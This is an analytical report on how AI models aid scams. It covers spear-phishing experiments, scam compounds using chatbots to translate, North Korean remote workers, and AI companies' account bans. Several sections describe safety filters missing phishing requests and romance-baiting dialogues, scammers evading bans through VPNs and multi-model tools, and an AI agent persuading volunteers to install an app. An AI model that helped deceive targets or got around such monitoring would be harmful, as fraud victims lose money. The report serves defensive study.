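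Ordinary translation services will translate a payment reminder into Japanese without requiring a reason. In Splunk's test, both older translators and all three AI tools translated phishing emails into English. Google Translate can also display a translated copy of a web page under its own address, and from February 2025 phishers used such addresses to disguise their links. For some brands, these links made up almost half of a month's reports before the practice died down in August. Hiratsuka (平塚) says it is hard to judge, when an email is sent, whether a link through a legitimate service is malicious. A translation service given only a paragraph about an overdue invoice has even less information to judge by.

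This supports OpenAI's argument that users can get the same help from other tools, at least for short messages. If a chatbot refused to translate the forged reminder for Osaka, the fraudster could open a translation site in a few seconds, though his letter might then lack the apology to customers who had already paid.

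## Experiments on phishing emails written by AI

The most quoted figure about AI phishing is that 54% of recipients click the link in an AI-written email, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Chen and colleagues cite it, as does Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report. The numbers come from a university experiment, not from criminals' campaigns. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 students and other people connected to universities. Each person received one email, and the 12% rate for ordinary phishing came from three people clicking the link.

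### What the 12% group received

The researchers assigned the participants at random to four groups. The published percentages imply these head counts:

| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted spam, the same for everyone | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human expert | An invitation to apply for research assistant posts, the same for everyone | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI | Written by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each person, from a profile that an AI tool had compiled from the web | 14 of 26 (54%) |
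| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the profile or the wording | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The control email began as spam from the researchers' own inboxes. Email programs kept blocking it, so the researchers toned it down until it got through. The final version addressed the reader as "Dear Researcher", advertised an eight-week workshop for $320, and contained one obvious grammatical error, "I hope this email find you well". It gave a start date of 1 February 2024, whereas the sample emails for the other groups had deadlines in November 2024. If all the emails went out at about the same time, the workshop had ended months earlier.

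The other emails offered research work and didn't ask for money, so a student had several reasons to ignore the control email, and the missing "s" was probably the least important. The groups were also small, so the true click rate (the share of recipients who press the link) could be anywhere from about 4% to 29% for the control email and from 35% to 71% for the AI emails. The gap is real, but its size is very uncertain.

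The human expert's email is a better comparison, because it was also fluent and relevant to students. It did as well as the AI emails, even though everyone in the group got the same text. The AI's advantage was speed. The researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets and needed about 34 minutes per target, while the tool did it for about four cents.

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. In one of their middle cases, they assume that 54% of emails get a click and 2.35% of clicks lead to a payout of $136, so a click is worth about $3.20. A human expert who writes two emails an hour then makes about $3.46, less than the $5.47 he could earn in an ordinary job in Russia. With AI he sends 60 emails an hour and makes about $95 after costs and the lost wage. The click rate is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from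 sending more emails. A fraudster who writes his own payment reminder and only wants the English corrected gets very little of this speedup.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported the same click rates in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version of the work, published in June 2026. A recent date next to the 54% figure therefore doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the experiment.

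An earlier experiment had shown that fluent English isn't enough for a high click rate. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent 112 university participants an offer of a Starbucks gift card. A stock phishing email got 19–28% of them to click, and an email written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 30–44%. An email that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a fake message credible and relevant, got 69–79%. An email made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad got 43–81%. The lower figure in each range is the share of all recipients who clicked, and the higher one excludes people who neither clicked nor answered a later survey.

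GPT-4's email had no notable language errors, yet the manually written email got about twice as many clicks. The manually written email was shorter, had a logo and mentioned the students' own university, which GPT-4's email didn't. Spelling is only one of eight credibility factors in the V-Triad. The two emails also differed on several of the others, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

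### The same instructions for a person and a model

A much larger test came closer to comparing only the writing. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, worked with the security team of a large American university, which already sent its staff fake phishing emails as training. They studied lateral phishing, in which the message comes from a colleague's hijacked account. GPT-4 and a communications professional got the same instructions for three emails. The researchers then adjusted the human versions slightly so that each pair matched in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. They sent the emails to 9,129 employees, with these click rates:

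| Email | Human writer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks for details about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| The university offers glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unfamiliar colleague offers a remote job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Only the eclipse emails showed a difference between writers that was clearly larger than chance would explain. The story affected clicks far more than the writer did. The supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote them.

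Both writers were fluent, so this experiment can't show what happens when a model repairs bad English. If a fraudster would otherwise use a professional writer, the model adds about one click per hundred emails. Few petty fraudsters can afford a communications professional, but a gang can send a template written by one professional to thousands of people.

Counting clicks also overstates the harm, because fewer than half of the people who clicked entered data on the fake page. GPT-4's job offer got slightly more clicks than the human-written one (73 versus 68), but fewer people entered data (14 versus 18).

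Bethany and colleagues later questioned 34 of the employees who had entered data. On a five-point scale, these employees gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that the internal email address had influenced their trust, and 3.43 to the one about urgency. Some had looked for typos before entering their details, and finding none in these well-written emails may have reassured them.

### What personal details add

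Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, varied both the writer and the targeting. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training:

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Personalised email | 24.2% | 10.0% |

Generic emails got almost the same number of clicks whether a human or an AI wrote them, although the human's was a password notice and the AI's was an invitation to a survey. Personalised AI emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones.

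Part of that gap comes from who received the emails. The researchers could personalise an email only if they found information about the person online, and most of the generic emails went to people they had found nothing about. They also sent generic emails to some people who did have information online. Among those with little or a moderate amount, the click rate was about 12% for personalised AI emails and about 7% for generic ones. Among those with the most information, the rates were 6.3% and 5.6%. Each of these generic samples had only about 100 people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that personalisation raised clicks by much less than a factor of three.

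The most effective emails came from a senior researcher who spent five minutes looking up each target and two minutes writing. The researcher produced only 100 emails in nearly 12 hours. The AI emails cost about three cents each. The researchers generated them with freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no chatbot company could refuse the requests. They chose this setup because an attacker might want to avoid company services.

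The 10% click rate in the German experiment is far below the 54% in the American one, though both experiments used AI to research and write the emails. The German employees had just received training material and a warning about phishing. The American participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they may have been unusually willing to click.

In 2025 the news agency Reuters and Heiding sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That is no higher than the click rate for the workshop invitation sent to students in 2024. The volunteers received only AI-written emails, so the test can't show whether fewer of them would have clicked on ordinary phishing emails. It does show that chatbots can write emails that some older people fall for.

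Two newer experiments measured readers' opinions instead of clicks. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh had five AI models write roughly 18,000 emails based on 200 people's public Instagram posts. They then asked 70 participants to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw AI-written emails, and half saw real spear-phishing emails that people had reported to an industry database. Everyone also saw ordinary business emails.

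Participants rated the real phishing emails 4.44 for suspicion and the AI-written ones 2.75. Those who saw the AI-written emails rated ordinary business emails 3.11, slightly more suspicious than the phishing. But the participants weren't the emails' targets, so they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether its details were true.

Among the AI emails, suspicion fell as personalisation rose (a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and as the sender became more credible (−0.44). The researchers don't report a correlation for natural language. One may have been hard to detect, because a separate panel of AI judges had rated almost 100% of the AI emails as natural. The real phishing emails varied more, with 51% rated as natural, but the researchers didn't calculate correlations for them.

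Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that their AI emails' advantage over real phishing emails came mainly from the social media details and not from fluency alone. They base this on the AI emails' wide leads on personalisation and sender credibility and smaller leads on writing quality. But the two measures of writing quality they cite are how specific the request is and how technically sophisticated the email is. They leave out naturalness, on which the AI emails led by 49 percentage points, a similar lead to the one on sender credibility. Personal details may still have mattered more, but fluency could plausibly explain part of the difference.

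The September 2026 experiment avoids this problem by having one model, GPT-4o, write every email. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans for details about their jobs and showed each of them emails that used increasing amounts of this information:

| What the model knew | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
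| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so the last column isn't a click rate. The differences between the rows are more informative. With fluent English throughout, the extra details raised the share who would open the link by 11 percentage points.

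Some details made the emails less convincing. One participant dismissed an email about lesson plans because the job didn't involve them. Polished wording could also make an email less convincing. Slightly more of the participants' comments on style were negative than positive, and one participant took stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" as a sign of a scam. Others objected to a tone that was too friendly or too formal for their workplace. A model that corrects a fraudster's grammar may therefore also make the message sound less like the supplier he is imitating.

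### The missing experiment

People who use the 54% and 12% figures as evidence about grammar are assuming that the emails differed only in their English. In fact, the control email was both clumsier and less appealing. Separating the two would take four kinds of email, and this comparison covers only two of them:

| | Clumsy English | Fluent English |
|---|---|---|
| Unappealing, generic offer | 12% | Unknown |
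| Relevant offer | Unknown | 54% |

The experiment doesn't show how much correcting the English would add to a relevant offer. It would add only four percentage points if the same offer in clumsy English would have got 50%, but 39 if it would have got 15%. Since the control email had just one obvious grammatical mistake, though, language seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The missing experiment would vary only the quality of the language, with the same message and the same kind of target. A university or company could take a payment reminder with typical second-language mistakes and have a language model correct them without adding an apology, a deadline or a friendlier tone. It would then send accounts staff, at random, the original, the corrected version or a version from translation software, all from the same address and with the same amount due. The best measure would be the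 share of clerks who approve the payment without phoning the supplier, since that is what costs the company money. On that measure, the difference between the original and the language model's version would be the fluency uplift, and the difference between translation software and the language model would be the marginal uplift.

Such an experiment would need many people if the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successes from 4% to 5%, each group would need about 6,700 people. For a doubling from 4% to 8%, each would need about 550. With groups of 25, as in the 2024 experiment, only very large effects are likely to be detected. The experiment needn't cost much, because many organisations already send their staff fake phishing emails. They would only have to leave the mistakes in half of the emails.

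None of the experiments above does this, but a few results come close. In the 2024 experiment, a person improved the wording of about half the emails in the group that had human help. Three quarters of these edits were minor, such as changing a word or two. Fourteen people clicked in that group, the same number as in the fully automated one. Copy-editing made no visible difference, but the AI's English was already good, and the groups were too small to show a modest effect.

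In the same experiment, a formatting error in 11 of the human expert's 24 emails turned all the remaining text into a link. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13, and only one participant mentioned the mistake. This suggests that people can overlook an obvious flaw in an email that interests them. The higher click rate isn't evidence that mistakes make phishing more effective, because a larger link is easier to notice and to press by accident.

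The closest evidence on language itself is still the test in which typing errors lowered readers' trust in health forum posts. Together with the phishing experiments, it suggests that correcting mistakes makes a phishing email somewhat more effective, but that the story, the apparent sender and the personal details usually matter more. The phishing experiments tested only single emails. Researchers have separately tested trust built up over a week of chat, for romance-baiting.

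### Can a model spot the phishing?

AI models can often recognise a finished phishing email. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones and asked how suspicious each was. It flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But 18 emails is a very small sample for judging false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of them.

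Claude also had the sender's address, which it often cited as a reason for suspicion. A chatbot asked to correct a payment reminder usually doesn't have that address.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested whether safety filters could recognise requests for phishing before a model had written anything. They gave three filters 1,750 malicious requests. In their default settings, the filters caught 0%, 12% and 19% of them. The researchers then told the filters to look for four warning signs:

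- extracting details about a person from social media
- combining those details with a manipulation tactic
- copying the person's style
- producing an email that is ready to send and impersonates someone

With these instructions, the filters caught 93%, 84% and 96%.

That is a large improvement, but the first three are signs of tailoring rather than of help with fluency. A request to correct a payment reminder involves no social media profile and no instruction to copy a particular person's style. This is a reason to think models could refuse to build personalised scams for strangers without turning away many people who want their English corrected.

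### AI-written phishing and reported losses

Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails examined showed signs of AI use. Catalonia's cybersecurity agency gave the same percentage. Both figures measure how common AI use is, not how often the emails succeed. An email can show signs of AI use whether a model wrote it from scratch or only corrected two verbs. Fraudsters might also switch to AI simply because it saves time.

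Chen and colleagues also put reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models at just over $10.3 million. That is far less than the $3 billion lost to business email compromise that year, probably because victims rarely notice the use of AI. The FBI's own AI figures have the same weakness.

Trends over time are also inconclusive. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing reports rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only about the last year of that period. Bethany and colleagues found that phishing incidents at the university they studied rose 15%, from 1,947 in 2022 to 2,245 in 2023, and suggest that language models may be the cause. That is possible, but the increase covers only one year at one university, and phishing reports in Japan grew faster before ChatGPT's release than in 2023.

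A bank or an email provider would have to follow the same customers for several years to find out whether losses rise with the use of AI. It would need to record how many phishing emails reached them, how many of these were written with the help of AI, and how much money the customers lost to each kind. This is difficult because banks can't see the emails and email providers usually can't see the payments.

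## Scam compounds that use chatbots to translate

A phishing email needs one convincing paragraph, but a romance-baiter has to keep up a friendship for weeks, often in a language he doesn't speak. Much of this work happens in scam compounds, where criminal companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, house workers and make them defraud people online. Many of the workers came for what they thought was an ordinary job and couldn't leave. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

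### How a compound works

Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers, for example by pretending to have the wrong number. They ask about each person's job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. Because they screen people with questions, they have little need to filter them with deliberate spelling mistakes.

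In the line stage, a worker writes to the remaining targets every day for weeks, posing as an attractive and successful friend. One survivor played a businesswoman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask her for details. Once a target trusts this friend, senior staff take over for the sinker stage. They lead the target to a fake investment platform, often let him withdraw a little money at first, and invent fees when he asks for the rest.

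In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87%, or about 260 people, held scripted conversations in the hook and line stages. The share may differ elsewhere, since the researchers mapped only this division in such detail.

Workers come from dozens of countries, their targets live all over the world, and the bosses mostly speak Chinese. A worker may have to write to a target in English, understand her reply and then update a supervisor in Chinese. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates organised crime and conflict, describes a program that compounds can buy for this, called KT Smart Translation. It puts Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago in one window, next to the worker's social media accounts. Together these services cover more than 100 languages, and supervisors can have the chat logs translated into Chinese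 at any time. C4ADS concludes that bosses can now recruit workers whatever languages they speak.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026) summarises a news report about Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers in Myanmar forced to use the KT program to impersonate women. The program also monitored his performance. He said that he was beaten for poor results and later paid about $5,300 for his release.

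### What workers say about ChatGPT

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. The insiders routinely used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on the chat so far. Writing replies goes beyond the help with fluency that polishing and translation provide, because the model also supplies the content.

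One worker said, "I do not speak a single word English," and considered ChatGPT much better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Another former worker, Okindo, gave a similar account in Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). He posed as a Texas cattle rancher and an Alabama soybean producer, and ChatGPT helped him and his colleagues sound American, even in their use of local expressions.

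These accounts suggest that a chatbot adds more to a long conversation than to a short notice, but they are weaker evidence about the number of victims. The workers compared the tools by how the text seemed to them, and those who speak no English can't judge it well. The researchers found their interviewees through aid organisations, survivor networks and their own contacts, so 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every compound uses ChatGPT. Compounds were also making large sums before chatbots became common in them. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years, and they say language models became the main writing tool in 2024.

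If ChatGPT declined to translate a message, a worker using the KT program could switch to another of the program's services in the same window, though the translation might be slightly flatter.

### A week of chat with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the line stage by itself. They told volunteers that the study involved chatting with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, but the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

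Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. They also sent the AI most of their messages and rated it higher on overall trust, and one called it a very good listener.

This experiment measures the effect of letting a model conduct the conversation, not of polishing or translation. The AI chose what to say, remembered what the volunteer had told it and got back in touch after a silence. Nobody in the test needed a translator, and the researchers made the AI's English less polished, with looser punctuation and a few typos, because perfect messages would have looked suspicious.

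The percentages represent ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. That difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four also installed the AI's app. The human also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had brought up two days earlier. Some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful.

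The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. A real scammer has months of practice and may face violence if he fails, so he might do better. The volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, and installing a free app is a much smaller decision than sending someone your savings.

According to the insiders, compounds hadn't fully automated the line stage because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. That may be changing as models get cheaper. If compounds do automate the whole stage, the important decision for an AI company will be whether its model may keep up a false identity for weeks. Refusing to correct English wouldn't stop this kind of scam, since a model that writes the messages itself doesn't need its grammar corrected.

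### Why filters missed the conversations

Gressel and colleagues tested whether safety filters would notice this kind of fraud. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues that ended before anyone lost money, and experts on the fraud checked a sample. The researchers then ran every message through three filters that AI developers can add to their products.

None of the filters correctly identified any of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

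Two of the filters, from OpenAI and Google, screen for abusive or otherwise harmful language. They also missed all the tax scams and online shopping scams that the researchers tried, so their failure on romance-baiting isn't surprising. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is more informative because it flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the shopping scams, in which the scammer makes threats or demands money. In the romance-baiting dialogues, he asks whether the target has eaten and tells her to sleep well, so a filter that blocked such messages would also block ordinary affectionate ones.

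The researchers argue that this leaves a serious gap, because criminal groups already use commercial models and exploit the same warmth and attentiveness that make the models useful. They want companies to look for warning signs in how a conversation develops, such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to investments. They also want models to disclose that they are AI, and users to have ways of testing whether they are chatting with a person.

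Tracking whole conversations makes more sense than checking each message, but it isn't a reliable basis for refusing anyone. Couples who speak different languages also use translation, and they become intimate and talk about money. Suppose a million accounts translate private chats and 1,000 of them belong to scammers. A detector that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 scammers and 9,990 honest people. Those flags could still help an investigator decide where to look, but refusing to translate for every flagged account would turn away about eleven honest people for each scammer. Compounds also hand targets over to senior staff before the financial stage, so the warning signs may be spread over several accounts.

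### What OpenAI found in scammers' accounts

OpenAI publishes reports on groups it has banned from ChatGPT. According to one of them, *Scam operations* (2025), most scammer interactions in the networks OpenAI had disrupted involved fairly simple tasks such as translation. The networks probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In one case, scammers filled a WhatsApp group with half a dozen invented investors and had ChatGPT translate the investors' whole discussion from Chinese all at once.

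Earlier and later cases look much the same:

- A romance-baiting network probably based in Cambodia mainly translated chats between Chinese and Japanese or English, in both directions, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025).
- Scammers who offered people fake jobs writing reviews used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Urdu and English, as OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes. They also occasionally had it proofread their websites.
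- Fake law firms promised to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. Their most common request was to translate messages to and from these victims, sometimes into "American English" or a lawyer's style, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

These cases cover only groups that OpenAI caught, and a group that just translates may be harder to catch than one that also forges documents. If so, translation could make up an even larger share of scammers' chatbot use than it does in the reports.

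Good translation often wasn't enough to convince people. Some targets of the romance-baiting network told the scammers they had recognised the scam, and many people offered the fake jobs were sceptical. OpenAI thinks the job scam probably succeeded with only a small share of its targets. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI says that how scammers reach people significantly affects their success, however much they use AI. One network advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and the targeted adverts seem to have brought in many of its victims.

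OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) gives the clearest picture of a compound. It describes a network that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and some members posed as police officers collecting fines. It used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets and to translate messages between staff. Other requests concerned workers' debts, salary deductions and expired visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape.

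Some of these users were probably trafficking victims, although OpenAI says it can't determine any individual's circumstances. If a model won't translate a message and a worker misses a quota, the bosses may punish the worker. That isn't a good reason to help with the fraud, since the target may lose everything she has. But a company should consider how a refusal could affect the worker, and its records may contain evidence of forced labour as well as fraud.

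### Help for people who receive scam messages

People also use ChatGPT to check suspicious messages. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used it to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. For every scam operation described in the report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone and suggest what to do.

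The estimate comes from OpenAI, which benefits from it, and it compares numbers of uses rather than money lost or saved. A scammer may send one translated message to thousands of people, while a cautious user may check a message that she would have ignored anyway. Even so, the estimate shows a problem with refusing to translate text that looks like a scam. A woman in Osaka who receives an English message offering a lucrative investment might ask a chatbot to translate it into Japanese. A scammer who wants to send her the message in Japanese would make the same request. If the model refuses both, the scammer can use another translator, and the woman loses a chance to be warned.

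A model can avoid some of this harm by translating the message and adding that it looks like a common investment scam. The warning helps someone who received the message without helping the scammer, and it barely inconveniences an honest writer if the model is wrong.

### Finding and banning accounts

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI places translation in a "gray zone" because the same request can be innocent or abusive depending on its context. The company says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated requests. The Poipet case shows how this account-level enforcement works.

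WhatsApp gave OpenAI's investigators a lead, and they found a group of connected accounts whose activity made sense only as fraud. Between them, the accounts' users invented dating profiles and investment experts, made images of forged passports and recorded fines for workers. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

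OpenAI's leads on scammers have come from several sources. A tip from Meta started the investigation of the fake jobs. Another group of scammers texted one of OpenAI's investigators. OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared what it and C4ADS had found about scam software. OpenAI also shares leads, and after it reported the romance-baiting network, Meta traced the activity to a newly established compound in Cambodia.

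The same approach would distinguish the bookkeeper from the invoice fraudster. Over a year, her account would contain reminders from one furniture maker to its customers, while his might contain reminders from 40 unrelated suppliers, all asking for payment to the same few bank accounts. Honest users don't have to explain themselves to a model, and a company can require much stronger evidence to ban an account than a model has when it refuses a single message.

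This makes account-level enforcement the milder measure for most honest users, but it reduces privacy. To find such patterns, a company has to store people's text, connect it across conversations and sometimes have an employee read it. The bookkeeper's reminders contain her customers' names and debts, and a scammer's account contains the private messages of the person he is deceiving, who never agreed to OpenAI's terms. Deciding whether to refuse also requires a model to process the text, but the company doesn't have to keep it afterwards or compare it with earlier conversations.

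Investigations also take time, and each month of delay could mean hundreds more victims. OpenAI estimates that the fake dating service was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month before the ban. But refusing the translations from the start might not have protected many of them if the group had software like KT.

OpenAI says that large scam centres typically try to start again after a ban and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. C4ADS found that one scam tool advertised a way to keep customer data when a messaging account was banned. The company that made it, which shut down in December 2025, had another program that connected to more than 20 AI models, so users could switch if they lost access to one. Of 34 workers interviewed about AI, 30 reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location and makes a returning group harder to recognise.

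C4ADS suggests that AI companies check the identity of customers who build their own software on a model, and that translation providers track the volume and origin of requests. An identity check seems promising for programs like KT, because banning one business customer might cut off many workers at once. Volume is a weaker signal, because a hotel chain or an export company also translates thousands of messages. The VPNs would hide the origin of many scammers' requests.

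Returning after a ban is still more trouble for a group than rewording a refused request. It has to open new accounts and change how it works, and other companies may now recognise it. WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups where the scammers had posed as investors, and the scammers had to tell their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Refusing to translate a message wouldn't have alerted WhatsApp, and might have led the scammers to use a translation service where nobody was looking for them.

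Letting the translation continue while investigators gather evidence is morally objectionable because the company is then helping with a fraud it already suspects. This objection is strongest once the company has good evidence. At that point it should ban the accounts quickly, and a model should refuse if the user makes the purpose plain. OpenAI says its models refuse requests that break its anti-fraud rules. The fake dating service used ChatGPT to generate a record that listed each victim and the sum the scammers hoped to extract. A request like that gives a model far more reason to refuse than a love message does.

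Companies may not pay for investigations. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told AP that facilitating scams currently costs American technology companies nothing, so they have no reason to spend money to prevent them. Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that can penalise companies for doing too little. OpenAI's case studies show that it does investigate, but they leave out how many scam networks it missed, how many honest users it banned by mistake and how soon the banned groups returned.

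The method also works much better against a compound than against one person, because a compound uses many accounts for months and leaves records of its staff, fines and victims. A fraudster who uses a chatbot once to correct a payment reminder leaves almost no pattern to find, unless the company he cheated reports him and someone can connect the reminder to his account.

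## North Korean remote workers who apply for jobs in English

Workers acting for North Korea apply for remote jobs, mostly in technology, under false or stolen identities. Because their fraud consists of holding a job, they may need good English every working day for months, whereas someone who forges a payment reminder needs it once. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85–90% of their pay, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), and uses the money for its weapons programmes.

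The workers live mainly in North Korea, China and Russia, so they need help to appear local. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by the United States and its allies, describes the usual method, the "laptop farm". The employer sends a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid helper there keeps the laptop running, and the worker controls it from abroad.

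*Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea*, from Security Affairs, reports that Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Korean remote workers from October 2020 to October 2023. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 American businesses and two international ones, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. The Justice Department says the scheme brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, so many of the jobs probably lasted months. A judge sentenced Chapman to 8.5 years in prison in July 2025.

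Her case was one of the largest, but it was only a small part of North Korea's worker schemes. The US Treasury says the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers*.

Unlike the victim of a forged invoice, the employer usually gets some work for its money. But the FBI says the workers almost always take company data, since most must record their screens to prove they are working. Some also extort their employers.

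### What the workers use models for

*Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a large group of accounts belonging to these workers. About 80% of the accounts' use was consistent with the workers already having jobs. Anthropic concluded that the workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept engineering jobs.

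In Anthropic's breakdown of their activity, by contrast, programming of various kinds made up 90% and interview preparation 10%, with no category for language. The programming figure may include some language help, for example when a worker pastes in a manager's message and asks both what it means and how to change the code.

The evidence about language comes from Anthropic's description of the requests and from examples its staff wrote to resemble them. In one example, a user asks what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". In another, a user who misspells "writer", "interest" and "government" asks for a letter applying for a government job.

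OpenAI's June 2025 report covers similar accounts, though OpenAI couldn't confirm the users' nationality or whether anyone hired them. One group automatically generated résumés to match particular job descriptions. Another group, probably contractors, used ChatGPT to fill in applications, complete coding tests and answer interview questions as they came up. Some users also wanted to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country.

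Microsoft's 2026 reports describe much the same uses. Microsoft (2026) says that applicants use AI to search many job advertisements and extract the skills and wording employers want. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists translation as one of several common malicious uses of AI and says that people still choose the goals and targets. The workers also use voice changers to hide their accents and the Face Swap app to put their own faces on stolen identity documents, according to ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?*.

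A model that refused to polish text would affect only part of this scheme, because workers could still get help with code and their forged passports would be just as convincing.

Fluent text would not be enough to get a worker through an interview either. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes one group from the inside, after getting invitations to its two Slack workspaces. The group divides its members into "callers", whom it picks for their spoken English, and developers, who do the technical work. One new caller, Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. ChatGPT wrote her false biography and a five-minute introduction to read out, but the group still needed someone who could speak English. Within days, Jasmine was talking to a client's chief executive.

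### English every day, for months

This case is probably the strongest evidence that help with fluency can make a large difference to a fraud. Remote workers have to understand and answer new messages every day, and they may lose their salary if they can't.

The security company CrowdStrike says the workers aren't fluent in English and probably hold three or four jobs at once. It calls tools that let them communicate in English "especially crucial", in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI*. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders and so may overstate the threat, but simple arithmetic supports its claim about the tools. A worker who writes 15 messages a day in each of four jobs would write about 1,300 a month, and hardly any could come from a template.

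He also has more to lose from clumsy English than an honest foreign colleague. Many programmers write imperfect English and nobody minds, but if a man who claims to have grown up in Ohio does so, his manager may start to wonder who he is. A group can avoid this problem by inventing people whose home countries would explain imperfect English. The group McKenzie joined had some choice, because it had prepared about 1,200 identities for eight countries.

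Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another case of sustained dependence on a model. An operator in China who didn't speak Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria over several days. Claude wrote in Syrian dialect, translated their replies as they arrived, and advised the operator on what to say, so this case too mixes help with language and help with content.

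None of these companies measured how well the workers would have done without help. People often ask a model to write things they could have written themselves, only more slowly. Anthropic saw only the accounts it caught, and the workers who rely most on Claude may be the easiest to catch. It banned the accounts but doesn't say whether the workers then lost their jobs, which would have been the best test of how much they needed Claude.

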